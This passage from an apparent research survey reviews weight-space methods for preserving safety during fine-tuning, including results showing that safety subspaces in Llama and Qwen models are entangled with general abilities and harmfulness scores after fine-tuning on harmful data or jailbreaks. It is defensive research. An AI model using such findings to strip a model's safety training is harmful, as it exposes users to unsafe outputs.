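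Separability can also vary between layers of a model. In ResNet-50, the overlap between forget and retained directions was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and 0.4 to 0.6 in the last block, where 1 means the retained directions fully contain the forget directions. Leaving the first 35 layers unedited improved accuracy on retained and held-out images by two to five points.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety is separable in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-aligned version and took the main output directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models and kept only the part of each update that lay in this subspace.

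The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning on math problems mixed with 20% harmful examples. Another language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Math accuracy | Harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Half of the directions, random | 52% | 1.68 |
| Half of the directions, main alignment ones | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

Keeping the alignment directions in the update increased both harmfulness and math accuracy more than keeping random directions did. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, keeping them should have affected harmfulness much more than math. Removing them also failed to separate the two, since it reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did and reduced math accuracy faster.

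Ponkshe and colleagues then compared the main directions of different updates. Those from harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with those from useful fine-tuning than with those of the alignment update. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that defenses based on subspaces have fundamental limits.

This is strong evidence against one way of finding safety directions but weaker evidence against confinement in general, because the projections restricted outputs, while AlphaEdit, SAGE and Unmerge restrict inputs. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that math prompts and harmful prompts share many of their main directions. The two sets could still differ along a minor direction, and Arditi and colleagues had already found that a single direction mediates refusal.

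Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, cite the entanglement result and respond by changing the coordinates. They collect the inputs to a weight matrix W while the model processes harmful requests and refusals. The main directions of these inputs form the columns of a matrix U and serve as the new axes, so the weights in the new coordinates are WU. The method freezes the 10% of entries of WU that most affect the loss on the safety data and fine-tunes the rest.

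They tested this on a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, averaging a harmfulness score over direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The score was 53.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0 when they froze 10% of the original weights, and 18.4 when they froze half of them. Freezing 10% in the new coordinates lowered it to 14.7. How separable safety looks therefore depends heavily on the coordinates, so choosing individual weights, as TaLoS does, may miss a separation that exists along other directions.

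The training method may matter as well. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measured how similar safety updates are to the main directions of the original weights. The similarity was usually below 0.1 with LoRA and above 0.4 when all the weights were trained.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) restricts inputs during fine-tuning so that an adapter can't change a matrix's output on harmful prompts. Llama 2 7B Chat stayed as safe as before while learning new tasks, and harmfulness remained low with up to 20% unsafe training data, the same share as in the test by Ponkshe and colleagues. This is compatible with their result because the defense needs harmful prompts to differ from ordinary ones as inputs, but doesn't need harmful and useful training to change the weights along different directions.

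Other researchers use the same idea in reverse, to protect general abilities during safety training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projects safety updates into the null space of inputs from general tasks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the part of each safety gradient that lies along the gradients for general abilities and recalculates those directions periodically because they change during training.

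If no fixed direction separates two behaviors well enough, an editor can move the parameters along a curve instead of a straight line. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, argue that negation also affects the model on other data because weight disentanglement is only approximate. They connect the original model to an already unlearned one by a curve in parameter space and train the curve's middle control point to keep the error low on retained data and high on the data to forget. The editor then picks a model on the curve. This method requires further training on both kinds of data, whereas SAGE and Unmerge need only recorded activations.
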